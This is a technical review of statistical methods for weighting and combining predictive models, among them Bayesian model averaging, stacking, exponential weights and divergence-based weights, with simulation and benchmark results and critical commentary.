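For models with fixed forecasts, compare two objectives:

$$\text{Average loss:}\quad \sum_k w_k \ln\frac{w_k}{\pi_k} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_k w_k \ln p_k(y_i)$$

$$\text{Mixture loss:}\quad \sum_k w_k \ln\frac{w_k}{\pi_k} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^n \ln \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i)$$

Exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 minimise the average-loss objective. The mixture-loss objective has the same penalty for moving away from the prior weights, but its logarithm is outside the sum over models.

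The average loss is linear in the weights, so it pulls them towards a corner of the simplex, and this pull grows with n. The mixture loss is curved and can have its minimum between the corners. If we set its slopes equal, the solution satisfies

$$w_k \propto \pi_k \exp\!\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p_k(y_i)}{M_i}\Big), \qquad M_i = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(y_i).$$

The weights still have an exponential form, but each exponent now depends on all the weights, through the same ratio that exponentiated gradient uses. A model that would improve the mixture therefore regains weight, and in large samples the weights come close to those of the best mixture.

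In the example of the normal forecasters, suppose the list contains only N(3,1) and N(4,1), with equal prior weights, and the truth is N(3.4,1). The best mixture gives N(4,1) a weight of 0.382. With expected losses in place of observed ones, the two objectives give it these weights:

| n | Average loss | Mixture loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.38 |

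The prior matters most when data are scarce. After a single observation of 2.6, stacking gives N(3,1) all the weight, while the mixture-loss objective gives it 0.68 and exponential weights give it 0.71. With equal prior weights, the penalty never exceeds ln K, so for any sample size the mixture's total log loss on the data is at most ln K above the lowest that any fixed weights could achieve.

### Divergence-based weights

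Vassend adapts the mixture-loss objective to models that an analyst has already fitted, by whatever method. Let $\hat p_k$ be the forecast of model k after fitting it to all the data. The prior weights have to correct for each model's optimism, which Vassend defines as

$$\mathrm{op}_k = -\sum_{i=1}^n \ln \hat p_k(\tilde y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^n \ln \hat p_k(y_i),$$

where $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_n$ are new observations from the same process. The prior weights are proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{op}_k}$. If the analyst estimates optimism by the number of parameters, as the AIC does, a model with two parameters has about 20 times the prior weight of a model with five. These weights do not express a belief that any model is true.

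Substituting them into the mixture-loss objective and dropping a constant gives

$$\min_w \; \sum_k w_k \ln w_k + \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{op}_k - \sum_{i=1}^n \ln \sum_k w_k\, \hat p_k(y_i), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's optimism, for example by five-fold cross-validation.
2. Fit each model to all the data and record the density it gives to each observation.
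3. Minimise the objective over the weights.

The objective is strictly convex, so it has a single solution, and a standard optimiser finds it almost instantly. Cross-validation requires five extra fits per model, but the AIC penalty requires none. If we use the AIC penalty and replace the mixture loss with the average loss, the same prior gives ordinary Akaike weights.

To justify using a KL divergence as the penalty, with a factor of exactly 1, Vassend starts from a general penalty $c\sum_k w_k f(\pi_k/w_k)$, where c is a positive constant and f is a smooth convex function with f(1) = 0. He then imposes the boundary condition that, if the analyst has to put all the weight on one model, the rule must choose the model that ordinary selection would choose, which is the one with the lowest sum of training loss and optimism.

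At corner k the penalty reduces to $c f(\pi_k)$, while ordinary selection adds $\mathrm{op}_k$, which equals $-\ln \pi_k$ plus a constant. The two rules must agree for all training losses, which can differ by any amount, so the difference in penalty between any two models must be the same under both rules. Together with $f(1) = 0$, this forces $c f(x) = -\ln x$ for x between 0 and 1. Because f is assumed to be real analytic, the same formula holds for all positive x. The penalty is then the KL divergence with a factor of 1.

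The theorem selects one penalty from a particular family, but penalties outside that family can also satisfy the boundary condition. For example, $\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{op}_k$ alone, which resembles the penalty in Mallows' criterion, gives the same choice at every corner. The KL penalty adds $\sum_k w_k \ln w_k$, which favours more equal weights. The boundary condition concerns only the corners, so it does not show that favouring more equal weights helps. In Vassend's simulations, a factor of 2 worked somewhat better in small samples and worse in large ones.

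Another theorem addresses small samples. Assume the training losses are positive, and let m be the smallest ratio, across the models, of total loss on new data to total loss on the training data. If m is large, every model overfits badly. Vassend proves that, with high probability, the mixture's expected total loss is then at most roughly the KL divergence from the prior weights plus terms that do not depend on the weights. Akaike-style exponential weights include the same divergence, and he gives this as the reason both methods do well with few data. But this is only an upper bound, and the prior weights themselves minimise it.

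The convergence theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the relevant expectations are finite. Each fitted forecast must also approach a fixed distribution, so that the average absolute difference between the two log densities goes to zero on both the training data and new data. Then, for any fixed weights, the objective divided by n converges to the expected log loss of the mixture. The entropy term is at most ln K in size, so it vanishes when divided by n, and the optimism per observation also goes to zero.

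The minimising weights converge if the best combination is unique and every model's limiting expected loss is finite, because the objective is convex. In practice, the estimated optimism must also become negligible relative to n. This convergence is not part of the theorem.

Vassend interprets the weights as relative trust in the models' predictions. This interpretation suits small samples, where the prior has a strong influence. In large samples, the weights behave like stacking weights and no longer rank the models. Ten copies of a model together count as one model with ten times the prior weight. This gives them an advantage of at most 2.3 nats in the whole objective, which matters less as data accumulate.

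### A prior over mixtures

Monteith and colleagues call their version of Minka's remedy, a prior density g(w) on the mixture weights, Bayesian model combination. With each weighting e of the classifiers as a hypothesis, the forecast is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_e p(e \mid D) \sum_k w_k^{(e)}\, p_k(y \mid x),$$

where D is the training data. This is again one convex combination of the classifiers, with each weight equal to its posterior mean. The 59,049 weightings in their test equal $3^{10}$, the number of ways to give each of ten trees one of three raw weights. In another version they draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one.

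A prior on models differs from a prior on weights, even if both give the same initial forecast. A prior on models assumes that one model generated all the data. A uniform density over the weights w assumes that a fixed mixture generated the data and that every mixing proportion is equally plausible. BMA is the special case in which the prior g on w puts all its probability on the corners of the simplex, where one model has all the weight. Bayesian updating can then move probability between corners, but not to mixtures that the prior excluded.

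With a uniform prior density, the posterior for the weight on N(4,1) is centred near 0.38 after 1,000 observations, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Its width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ around the best weight. If the best combination is a single model, the posterior concentrates on that model instead. The posterior also measures how uncertain the weights are, which an optimiser's single estimate does not.

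The computation grows quickly with the number of models. Allowing three possible raw weights for each of 20 trees would produce about 3.5 billion weightings, so longer lists require sampling. An analyst can also estimate the models' parameters together with the weights. Yao and colleagues warn that this full mixture model can take a lot of computation, and that its parameters can be unstable or impossible to tell apart when the models are similar and the sample is small.

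### Mixing parameter values within one model

The same problem arises inside a single Bayesian model. Each value of the parameter θ is in effect a separate forecaster. The posterior weights these forecasters and usually concentrates on one value, even if a mixture of several would predict better.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, traces this to Jensen's inequality. For any distribution ρ over θ, the expected loss of the averaged forecast is at most the average of the expected losses, and Bayes' rule in effect minimises a bound on the latter. His alternative subtracts a measure of disagreement:

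$$\text{loss of the average} \;\le\; \text{average loss} - \mathrm{E}_y\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\rho\big(p(y\mid\theta)\big)}{2\max_\theta p(y\mid\theta)^2}\right].$$

The bound requires densities that never exceed some fixed value. The variance is zero if ρ puts all its weight on one parameter value, so the distribution that minimises the right-hand side never has a higher loss than the best single value. But it may not be the best mixture. For N(3,1) and N(4,1), minimising the bound gives N(4,1) a weight of about 0.16, well below the best mixture's 0.38. This still reduces the distance from the truth from 0.080 to about 0.03 nats, compared with 0.011 for the best mixture.

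Masegosa also derives a tighter bound. Neither bound has a closed-form minimum, so he either restricts ρ to a convenient family of distributions or trains a small set of models together. Without the variance term, all the models in the set could end up identical.

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC$^m$-Bayes*, instead draw m parameter values from the distribution q and score the logarithm of their average density. With r for the prior, they minimise

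$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\Big[\ln \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(y_i\mid\theta_j)\Big] + \frac{1}{\beta n}\,\mathrm{KL}(q, r).$$

With m = 1 and β = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian inference. A larger m moves the objective closer to the loss of the full mixture. For the two normal forecasters, the large-sample weight on N(4,1) is 0 with m = 1 and 0.28 with m = 2, and it approaches 0.38 as m grows. A weight of 0.28 achieves more than nine tenths of the possible gain. If the software already draws several parameter values at each step, the change can take one line of code, but computation increases with m.

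McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, optimise over all distributions Q on the parameter. With Π for the prior and log loss as the score, their posterior minimises

$$-\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln \int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(Q, \Pi).$$

No optimism correction is needed because each θ is a fixed forecaster rather than a model fitted to the data. In the underlying theory, λₙ grows roughly like $\sqrt n$ rather than n, so the prior fades more slowly than under Bayes' rule.

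They prove that this posterior's expected excess loss over the best average goes to zero, typically at a rate of $(\ln n)/\sqrt n$. If averaging can beat every single parameter value, this posterior predicts strictly better than the usual one in large enough samples. If the model is correct, any disadvantage relative to the usual posterior is at most of the order of that rate. The proofs assume independent data and require the mean score to approach its expectation uniformly over all possible averages, which takes extra restrictions under log loss. They also prove that the posterior itself converges to the best weights, but only when some average reproduces the true process exactly. They expect this convergence to hold more widely.

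McLatchie and colleagues interpret the posterior weight on a parameter value as roughly the share of the data that the value describes best. If no single value fits, the posterior stays spread out even with more data. They fit a logistic curve to 5,988 golf putts and find two peaks in the posterior for the effect of distance, which they suggest might reflect two groups of golfers. But the data record only distance and success, and mixing two logistic curves changes only the average success rate at each distance, so a single group whose success rate followed that average curve would fit equally well.

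The posterior has no explicit density, and an analyst cannot update it from its previous version and the newest observation alone. The 2025 method simulates many interacting parameter values and needs careful tuning. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, replace Q with m equally weighted parameter values. Under log loss their joint density is proportional to

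$$\prod_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(y_i\mid\theta_j)\Big)^{\alpha}\prod_{j=1}^m \pi(\theta_j), \qquad \alpha = \frac{m\lambda_n}{n}.$$

With α = 1, this is the ordinary posterior for an equally weighted mixture of m components, so standard samplers can draw from it. Under suitable conditions, the KL divergence between the approximation and the exact posterior is at most of order λₙ/m. In a model of crime in 85 French regions with m = 256, a standard sampler took about four hours to produce 4,000 draws. A sampler that updates the parameter values in parallel took about two minutes, but it requires α to be a whole number. With m = 16, the parallel sampler took about as long as ordinary Bayesian inference.

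These methods have the opposite aim to SafeBayes, which lowers the learning rate so that the posterior concentrates reliably on the best element. Masegosa considers that concentration the main reason Bayesian predictions are poor when the model is wrong. The right aim depends on what the analyst needs. In Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial example, the averaged forecast had a low log loss but a badly wrong mean. A rule that rewards a low log loss for the average could favour such a forecast, so it is risky for someone who will use only the mean.

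### Bootstrapping the scores

Yao and colleagues also propose pseudo-BMA+, which keeps separate scores but takes account of their uncertainty. Let $z_i^k$ be the log density that model k gave to observation i when the analyst left it out. In each of B rounds, she draws random non-negative weights $a_{1,b}, \dots, a_{n,b}$ on the observations, uniformly among all sets that sum to one, and recomputes the exponential weights. She then averages the results:

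$$w_k = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B \frac{\exp\big(n\sum_i a_{i,b}\, z_i^k\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(n\sum_i a_{i,b}\, z_i^j\big)}.$$

This procedure, the Bayesian bootstrap, requires no new model fits. Subtracting half of each score's standard error before exponentiating takes less computation, but the authors expect the bootstrap to work better because the individual log densities are often very skewed.

For two models, the recomputed log odds vary around their observed value with a standard deviation of about σ√n, so a model's averaged weight is close to the share of rounds in which it scores higher. For N(3,1) against N(4,1), in a sample where the log odds equal their expected value, the averaged weight is about 0.61 after 10 observations, 0.84 after 100 and 0.98 after 400. The ordinary exponential weight is already 0.99995 after 100 observations.

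The bootstrap greatly reduces false confidence but does not prevent concentration, because the gap in total scores grows like n and the bootstrap spread only like √n. If two different models are exactly tied, the weight of either one in a large sample is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Pseudo-BMA+ weights therefore measure how certain one model's lead over another is, but they do not estimate the best mixture. Yao and colleagues use them as a starting point for the stacking optimiser.

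### Weights that depend on the inputs

All these rules use the same weights for every forecast. As Vassend notes, other researchers have extended stacking so that the weights depend on the inputs x, and he suggests the same extension for his own rule. In hierarchical stacking, which Yuling Yao and others introduced in 2021, the mixture has the form

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p_k(y\mid x), \qquad w_k(x)\ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k(x)=1.$$

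A model that predicts well only in winter can then have a high weight in winter and none in summer. The prior is hierarchical, so it pulls the weights for different groups of cases towards common values unless the data show that they differ.

In Geweke and Amisano's example, each value's mean depends on the sign of the previous value. Letting the weights depend on that sign too can lower the log loss substantially, from 1.87 nats with the best fixed weights to 1.63. The best such weights use only the model with mean 1 after a positive value and only the model with mean −1 after a negative one. The jointly fitted mixture with constant weights has a log loss of 1.76.

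As n grows, the weights for each input should approach the best ones that the chosen form of w(x) allows. They may be 0 or 1 for some inputs without any one model getting all the weight for every input. But the analyst has to estimate more weights. With three models and 1,000 observations, estimating one set adds about 0.001 nats to the average log loss, and estimating separate sets for ten equally large groups adds about 0.01. The hierarchical prior reduces this added loss when the groups are similar, but she usually has to sample from a posterior rather than solve a small optimisation problem, and she must decide which inputs may affect the weights.

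## Simulations where the true process is known

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true process, generates data from it, and gives each weighting method only the data. She can include the true process in the model list (the M-closed case) or leave it out (the M-open case) and compare the two directly, including at sample sizes where limit theorems are not very informative. But her results hold only for the processes and lists she chose, and a small change to either can reverse them.

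### Three regressions with no predictors in common

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, used a list of three linear regressions, one on predictors 1 to 3, one on 4 to 6 and one on 7 to 9. The predictors were independent with variance 1, the true coefficients and the noise variance were all 1, and each data set had 100 observations. He kept the list fixed and tried four true processes. The risk in the table is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. Because the predictors are independent with variance 1, this equals the expected squared forecast error, excluding noise.

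| Predictors in the true process | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

BMA was best when the list of models included the true one. Its risk barely changed across the other three rows because the closest model, with predictors 1 to 3, lacks two true predictors in each row. Stacking's risk varied because it also depends on what the other two models can add.

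In the second row, each of the other models contains one of the missing predictors. The best weights that sum to one are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In large samples they reduce the squared error by 20%, about the same as the reported drop from 0.56 to 0.45. In the last row, the other two models contain no true predictors, so any weight on them only shrinks the coefficients of predictors 1 and 2. Stacking then cannot reduce the error, but it still has to estimate the weights.

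Clarke explains the difference in terms of bias and noise. Predictors 10 and 11 are unrelated to anything on the list, so leaving them out is like adding noise, which BMA handles well. Predictors 4 and 7 are on the list but not in the leading model, so leaving them out creates a bias that a mixture can reduce. Bates and Granger's condition leads to the same conclusion. In the second row, the expected product of the leading model's error and either other model's error is 2, below the leading model's mean squared error of 3. In the last row, the two numbers are equal.

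The absolute risks are hard to interpret. By Clarke's definition, leaving out two coefficients of 1 should produce a risk of at least 2, but the reported risk is 0.56. In the third row, the reported error drops by 32%, although a convex combination could reduce it by only 17% in large samples. Two of Clarke's four versions of stacking allow negative weights, which may explain this difference.

He also measured how far each true process was from the list by counting the predictors that appear in the true process or a model but not in both. Summed over the three models, the distances are 12, 13, 15 and 17. BMA won at 12 and 17, and stacking won at 13 and 15. But the distance to the *closest* model is 3 in all of the last three rows, so distance alone does not predict the winner, which also depends on the direction in which the true process departs from the list.

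### More lists and other kinds of departure

In his other experiments, Clarke drew the true coefficients from the same normal distribution that the models used as their prior, and usually used 50 or 100 observations. He compared four versions of stacking with squared error. The first left the weights unrestricted, and the second required them to sum to one. The third, a "truncated" version, set negative weights to zero after fitting and rescaled the rest. The fourth, a convex version, optimised the weights while requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one.

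| True process | Model list | BMA | Convex stacking | Best version of stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five predictors | Three models, each with one predictor squared | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Five predictors | Five such models | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Two predictors | Four models, each with one predictor squared or replaced by its signed square root | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Six squares and products | Six models with eight terms each | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
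| Six squares and products | Six models with four terms each | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.56 |

Stacking predicted better in every comparison in the table, by the largest margin when each model covered only part of the truth. The risk of 0.56 in the last row came from unrestricted weights. If several models each contain a few of the right terms, weights that sum to one shrink every effect, as in Le and Clarke's example with two predictors. Unrestricted weights can avoid this shrinkage, but they can also predict worse than BMA. On the list with signed square roots, unrestricted stacking had a risk of 1.35, compared with 0.98 for BMA.

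Clarke concluded that even small errors in the models can make BMA predict worse than stacking. In one experiment the true process was a sum of three predictors. When both lists of models included the true process, BMA had a risk of 0.043 on each, and convex stacking had 0.045 and 0.048. When he changed the exponents of two predictors from 1 to 0.8 and 1.2, BMA's risk rose to 6.25 on both lists. Convex stacking was only slightly better, at 6.03 and 6.17. Only the truncated version did much better, at 4.53, but it does not minimise any stated loss.

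The results were even closer when the list contained every subset of the four predictors. The true process was the sum of all four, sometimes with an extra term.

| Extra term in the true process | BMA | Convex stacking | Truncated stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Product of two predictors | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Square of a predictor | 1.61 | 1.58 | 2.08 |
| Both | 2.66 | 2.66 | 3.05 |

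One of the models on this list already contains all four predictors, which leaves little for a mixture to add.

Clarke then rescaled the extra term so that it varied as much as the other terms. BMA did best when the extra term was a square or a product. Truncated stacking did best when the term was a signed square root or a predictor cut off at zero. The size of the extra coefficient also mattered. With a signed square root, the risk of truncated stacking was 2.44 times BMA's in the tenth of runs with the smallest extra coefficients and 0.71 times in the tenth with the largest. Truncated stacking began to beat BMA around the sixth tenth. The risk of convex stacking stayed within 7% of BMA's from the fourth tenth upward for every extra term.

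Clarke calls departures that the listed models cannot approximate "unfortunate directions", and thinks that the list can easily accommodate squares and products. A simpler explanation is that squares and products of independent normal predictors are uncorrelated with the predictors themselves, so they act as pure noise in a linear model, like predictors 10 and 11 above. A signed square root is strongly correlated with its predictor, so a good forecast adjusts that predictor's coefficient to absorb the effect. Clarke's measure counts this adjustment as an error. He acknowledges that the measure equals forecast error only when the explanatory terms are independent, which they are not in many of his examples. Truncated stacking may therefore not forecast better in these cases, even though it leads on his measure.

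He also found that stacking usually improved relative to BMA as the noise decreased, because errors in the models then mattered more. He stressed that his examples were narrow, with predictors, coefficients and noise that all varied by similar amounts.

### The eight normal forecasters

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) simulated the example of the eight normal forecasters, with N(3.4,1) as the truth, in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, the published version of their 2017 paper. They used samples of 3 to 200 observations, repeated the experiment 500 times and scored each forecast on 200 new values. Stacking with log loss had a lower average log loss than BMA at all but the smallest sample sizes, consistent with its calculated long-run advantage of 0.069 nats per observation. Its mean squared error was also lower than BMA's and almost the same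 as that of stacking with squared error. Stacking with squared error produced forecasts with good means but broad, oddly shaped distributions.

The next simulation fixed the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of N(4,1) to the list of models. BMA's forecasts got worse, while stacking's hardly changed. With 15 observations, the expected log odds of N(3,1) against N(4,1) are 1.5, which would give N(4,1) a weight of 0.18 if these were the only two models. Ten copies, each with the same prior weight as N(3,1), would together get 0.69. An analyst can prevent this by giving similar models less prior weight, but must recognise them first. Stacking needs no such correction, as in the earlier example of primate milk.

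In the discussion published with the paper, Robert Winkler and colleagues pointed out that averaging the quantiles of N(3,1) and N(4,1) with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, instead of their densities, gives exactly the true distribution, N(3.4,1). This works because the true distribution has the same shape and spread as the candidates. When the true distribution is wider than the candidates, mixing their densities can widen the forecast, but averaging their quantiles cannot.

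### Fifteen predictors

For regression, Yao and colleagues adapted a design by Leo Breiman with 15 independent predictors, which all have small effects and together explain 80% of the variance of the outcome. In the M-open version, each of 15 models contains a single predictor. In the M-closed version, model k contains the first k predictors, so model 15 is true. Yao and colleagues tried seven methods on samples of 5 to 200 observations, repeated each experiment 100 times and compared average log losses on new data.

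In the M-open version, stacking with log loss did best, even in small samples. Pseudo-BMA+, the bootstrapped version of pseudo-BMA, always beat the ordinary version. BMA performed about as well as ordinary pseudo-BMA. It also beat choosing one model, but that advantage vanished as the sample grew. BMA's weights could stay spread out for a while because the loss gap between the best model and the next two is only about 0.005 nats.

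This version is an extreme case of misspecification. As specified, the models have no intercept, although the predictors average 5 and the outcome averages about 36. Each model's one slope therefore has to account for both the outcome's average and the predictor's effect. Even with its best slope, each model would have an expected log loss of at least about 3.3 nats, while a normal distribution that ignored the predictors but had the right mean and variance would have a loss of only 2.2. An analyst who noticed this would fix the models before averaging them.

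In the M-closed version, nearly all the methods gave the true model a weight close to 1 in large samples. The exceptions were BMA and choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood, which did much worse than the rest. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients, since BMA is optimal only on average over its priors.

Each coefficient had a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, but the true coefficients were all between about 0.1 and 0.8. With 200 observations, this prior lowers a model's log marginal likelihood by about 5 nats for each extra coefficient. The last predictor has a coefficient of 0.11 and improves the fit by only about 2 nats, so BMA tends to leave it out. The true model would need about 800 observations to overtake the one with 14 predictors. But leaving out this predictor should worsen each forecast by less than 0.01 nats, so the penalty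 does not obviously explain why BMA did so much worse at the largest sample sizes.

Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples of the M-closed version, mainly because Yao and colleagues approximated the leave-one-out densities by reweighting posterior draws from a single fit. With few data and many parameters, removing one observation can change the posterior so much that a handful of draws get most of the weight, which makes the estimated densities and the stacking weights unreliable. They found the approximation poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter, which for the largest model means fewer than 80 observations. Their software flags the problematic observations, and the analyst can refit the model leaving out each one in turn. Exact leave-one-out estimates also vary a lot in small samples, a problem they left to future work.

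A smaller experiment compared stacking with a full Bayesian mixture, which estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. The true process had three predictors, each model used one, and the samples had at most 50 observations. Stacking and pseudo-BMA+ both predicted better than the mixture, which took about 30 times as long to run. Geweke and Amisano proved that a mixture whose parameters are fitted together is never worse than a linear pool in the large-sample limit, but these samples contained too little information to fit it well. The result held for correlations between the predictors from −0.3 to 0.9. Similar models did not hurt stacking here, although Clarke had advised analysts to list dissimilar ones.

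Stacking with log loss can still give a poor mean. Grünwald and de Heide (2018), in *Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"*, tested it on the polynomial problem in which half of the observations lie exactly at (0,0) and the true curve is flat. With 30 models and 50 observations, stacking produced a less wiggly curve than BMA but clearly overfitted more than SafeBayes, which lowers the learning rate. Stacking caught up with SafeBayes at about 80 observations, and BMA did so at about 120. They used only simulated samples on which the leave-one-out approximation looked reliable, which they acknowledge may have biased the comparison. Choosing a single model by its leave-one-out log loss gave very similar results, so they do not think this selection of samples caused the overfitting.

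### Ten random regressions

Vassend varied both the true process and the candidate models. The true process had 20 predictors with random coefficients, ten of which he set to zero in half of the settings. The predictors were either independent or had pairwise correlations of 0.5. For each run he built ten regressions, each with one to five randomly chosen predictors, and fitted them by maximum likelihood to between 10 and 200 observations. He repeated this 1,000 times and measured the root mean squared error on 200 new observations.

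Exponential weights predicted substantially better than stacking in the smallest samples, but worse in larger ones. Vassend's divergence-based weights, which score the mixture but start from a prior that penalises optimism, did about as well as exponential weights in the smallest samples and as well as stacking in larger ones.

Exponential weights and stacking used the same five-fold cross-validation, so the difference comes from how they used the held-out densities. Exponential weights depend only on the ten total scores, whereas stacking fits nine free weights to the individual densities, which is almost one free weight per observation when n is 10. The theory of aggregation predicts this kind of reversal. If we again take the unknown constants in its worst-case rates to be 1, aiming for the best combination of ten models is worthwhile only if mixing reduces the squared error by at least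 0.15σ² when n is 10 and at least 0.04σ² when n is 200.

In a separate test with one fixed process and one fixed list, the divergence-based weights also varied less from sample to sample than those of the other two methods, at every sample size. They still predicted best when Vassend replaced the normal noise with heavy-tailed noise from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Predictions were much worse when he used equal prior weights, and substantially worse when he replaced the KL divergence with a squared distance from the prior weights.

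Vassend also reran both versions of the design with 15 predictors. In the M-open version, pseudo-BMA+ predicted better than stacking with fewer than about 100 observations, and stacking predicted better in larger samples. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' result that stacking predicted better even in small samples. Vassend's curve for stacking closely resembled theirs, but his curve for pseudo-BMA+ showed much better predictions than theirs, and he could not find the cause.

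In the M-closed version, where the true model is one of the candidates, stacking, pseudo-BMA+ and divergence-based weights were about equally accurate with more than 25 observations, and in large samples all three gave the true model nearly all the weight. Vassend did not include BMA, so the rerun does not test the claim that BMA did badly when the true model was a candidate.

### Sample size, misspecification and priors

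In all three papers, stacking tended to beat exponential weights when the models' errors offset each other and there were enough data to estimate the weights. Clarke saw this with 50 to 100 observations and short lists of models, and Vassend saw it in the larger samples with 10 or 15 models. Misspecification alone was not enough, because stacking had no advantage when the missing terms were unrelated to everything on the list, as with predictors 10 and 11.

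When the true model was on the list, BMA was the best method in Clarke's simulations and among the worst in those of Yao and colleagues. Different priors probably explain much of the difference. Clarke's models used a normal prior with variance 1, and the true coefficients either came from that distribution or equalled 1, so the conditions were close to those under which BMA is optimal. Yao and colleagues used a prior more than ten times as wide as the largest true coefficient. An analyst who knows the likely size of the effects can expect results closer to Clarke's, but one who uses vague priors for convenience has less reason to trust BMA, even if the true model is on her list.

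The papers also measured success differently. Yao and colleagues scored whole distributions by log loss, whereas Clarke's risk and Vassend's root mean squared error depend only on the mean. The polynomial example shows that a method can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

The disagreement about small samples is unresolved. Clarke reported no results below 50 observations. In Vassend's random regressions, exponential weights did better when data were scarce, but Vassend used five-fold cross-validation and maximum likelihood, while Yao and colleagues used Bayesian fits and leave-one-out densities. Both papers ran the two designs with 15 predictors, and their results for pseudo-BMA+ contradict each other in the M-open version. Both papers came with code, so someone could run the two programs on the same simulated data sets to see where the results diverge.

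## Comparisons on real data

Nobody knows the true process behind real data, so researchers cannot calculate how far a forecast is from it or how much the best mixture would gain. They can still compare weighting rules on observations that the rules have not yet used. Benchmark studies randomly split each of many unrelated data sets into training and test cases. Forecasting studies predict each period in one long record from the periods before it.

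### Twelve data sets and six learners

Vassend tested his divergence-based weights on twelve public data sets, eight of them medical. The models were six standard classifiers: logistic regression, a penalised version of it called elastic net, gradient boosting, a support vector machine, a random forest and k-nearest neighbours. He trained them on a random 85% of the cases, set the weights using five-fold cross-validation, and measured log loss on the other 15%. He repeated this for 100 to 1,000 random splits, with fewer for larger data sets.

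| Data set | Cases | Exponential weights | Stacking with log loss | Divergence-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.272 | 0.287 | 0.270 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.275 |
| Heart disease 1 | 293 | 0.394 | 0.389 | 0.387 |
| Heart failure | 299 | 0.513 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Heart disease 2 | 303 | 0.400 | 0.393 | 0.390 |
| Diabetes | 520 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.076 |
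| Liver disease | 578 | 0.503 | 0.498 | 0.494 |
| Breast cancer | 682 | 0.102 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Australian credit | 689 | 0.330 | 0.323 | 0.322 |
| German credit | 999 | 0.495 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.418 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.345 | 0.321 | 0.326 |
| Mean | | 0.344 | 0.341 | 0.337 |

Stacking had a lower loss than exponential weights on eight of the twelve data sets. Among the four smallest, exponential weights beat every form of stacking only on the two smallest, with 65 and 99 cases, although Vassend writes that they did so on all four. On the other two, stacking was ahead by 0.005 and 0.001 nats. Exponential weights had a clear advantage in small samples in his simulations, but only two of the real data sets support it.

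More than half of the difference between the two means also comes from one data set, income prediction, without which the means would be 0.344 and 0.342. Concentration should matter most on this data set because it has about 25,600 training cases. With that many cases, a loss gap of 0.001 nats per case adds up to 26 nats, or odds of more than 100 billion to one. Exponential weights therefore effectively choose one classifier, and their loss was 0.024 nats per case higher than that of stacking.

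Vassend's own rule had the lowest mean loss. It did better than exponential weights on ten data sets and better than stacking on nine, with one tie in each comparison, but stacking did better on the two largest. Vassend's suggestion that his rule falls short where the best way to combine the classifiers is not linear cannot explain its losses to stacking, which is also linear. A more likely reason is that his rule uses each classifier's predictions on its own training data. His convergence theorem requires each classifier's optimism per case to go to zero, but a random forest's need not, because it usually reproduces most of its training labels however many cases it has seen.

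Vassend also tried *meta-learners*, second-stage models that take the six predictions as inputs and don't have to form a convex combination. The best of these nonlinear combinations had a lower loss than all three rules in the table on three data sets, with 0.065 on diabetes, 0.409 on wine quality and 0.312 on income. But this flexibility made predictions worse in small samples. On the cervical cancer data, a logistic regression used as the meta-learner had a loss of 0.705, slightly worse than the 0.693 from giving every patient a probability of one half.

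Most of these differences are a few thousandths of a nat. Vassend reports standard errors of 0.001 or less for the difference between the two best methods on each data set, but these measure variation between random splits of the same cases. The splits overlap heavily, so the standard errors understate how much the results could change with new patients or borrowers.

### Fifty data sets and ten decision trees

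In the tests by Monteith and colleagues, BMA had a low average accuracy but often matched bagging, which gives the same ten decision trees equal votes. Bagging was more accurate on 23 of the 50 data sets, BMA on nine, and they tied on 18. Their accuracies were less than one percentage point apart on 42 of the 50. Two of the data sets appear to be the same data on liver disorders and have identical results in every column, so there are probably only 49 different data sets.

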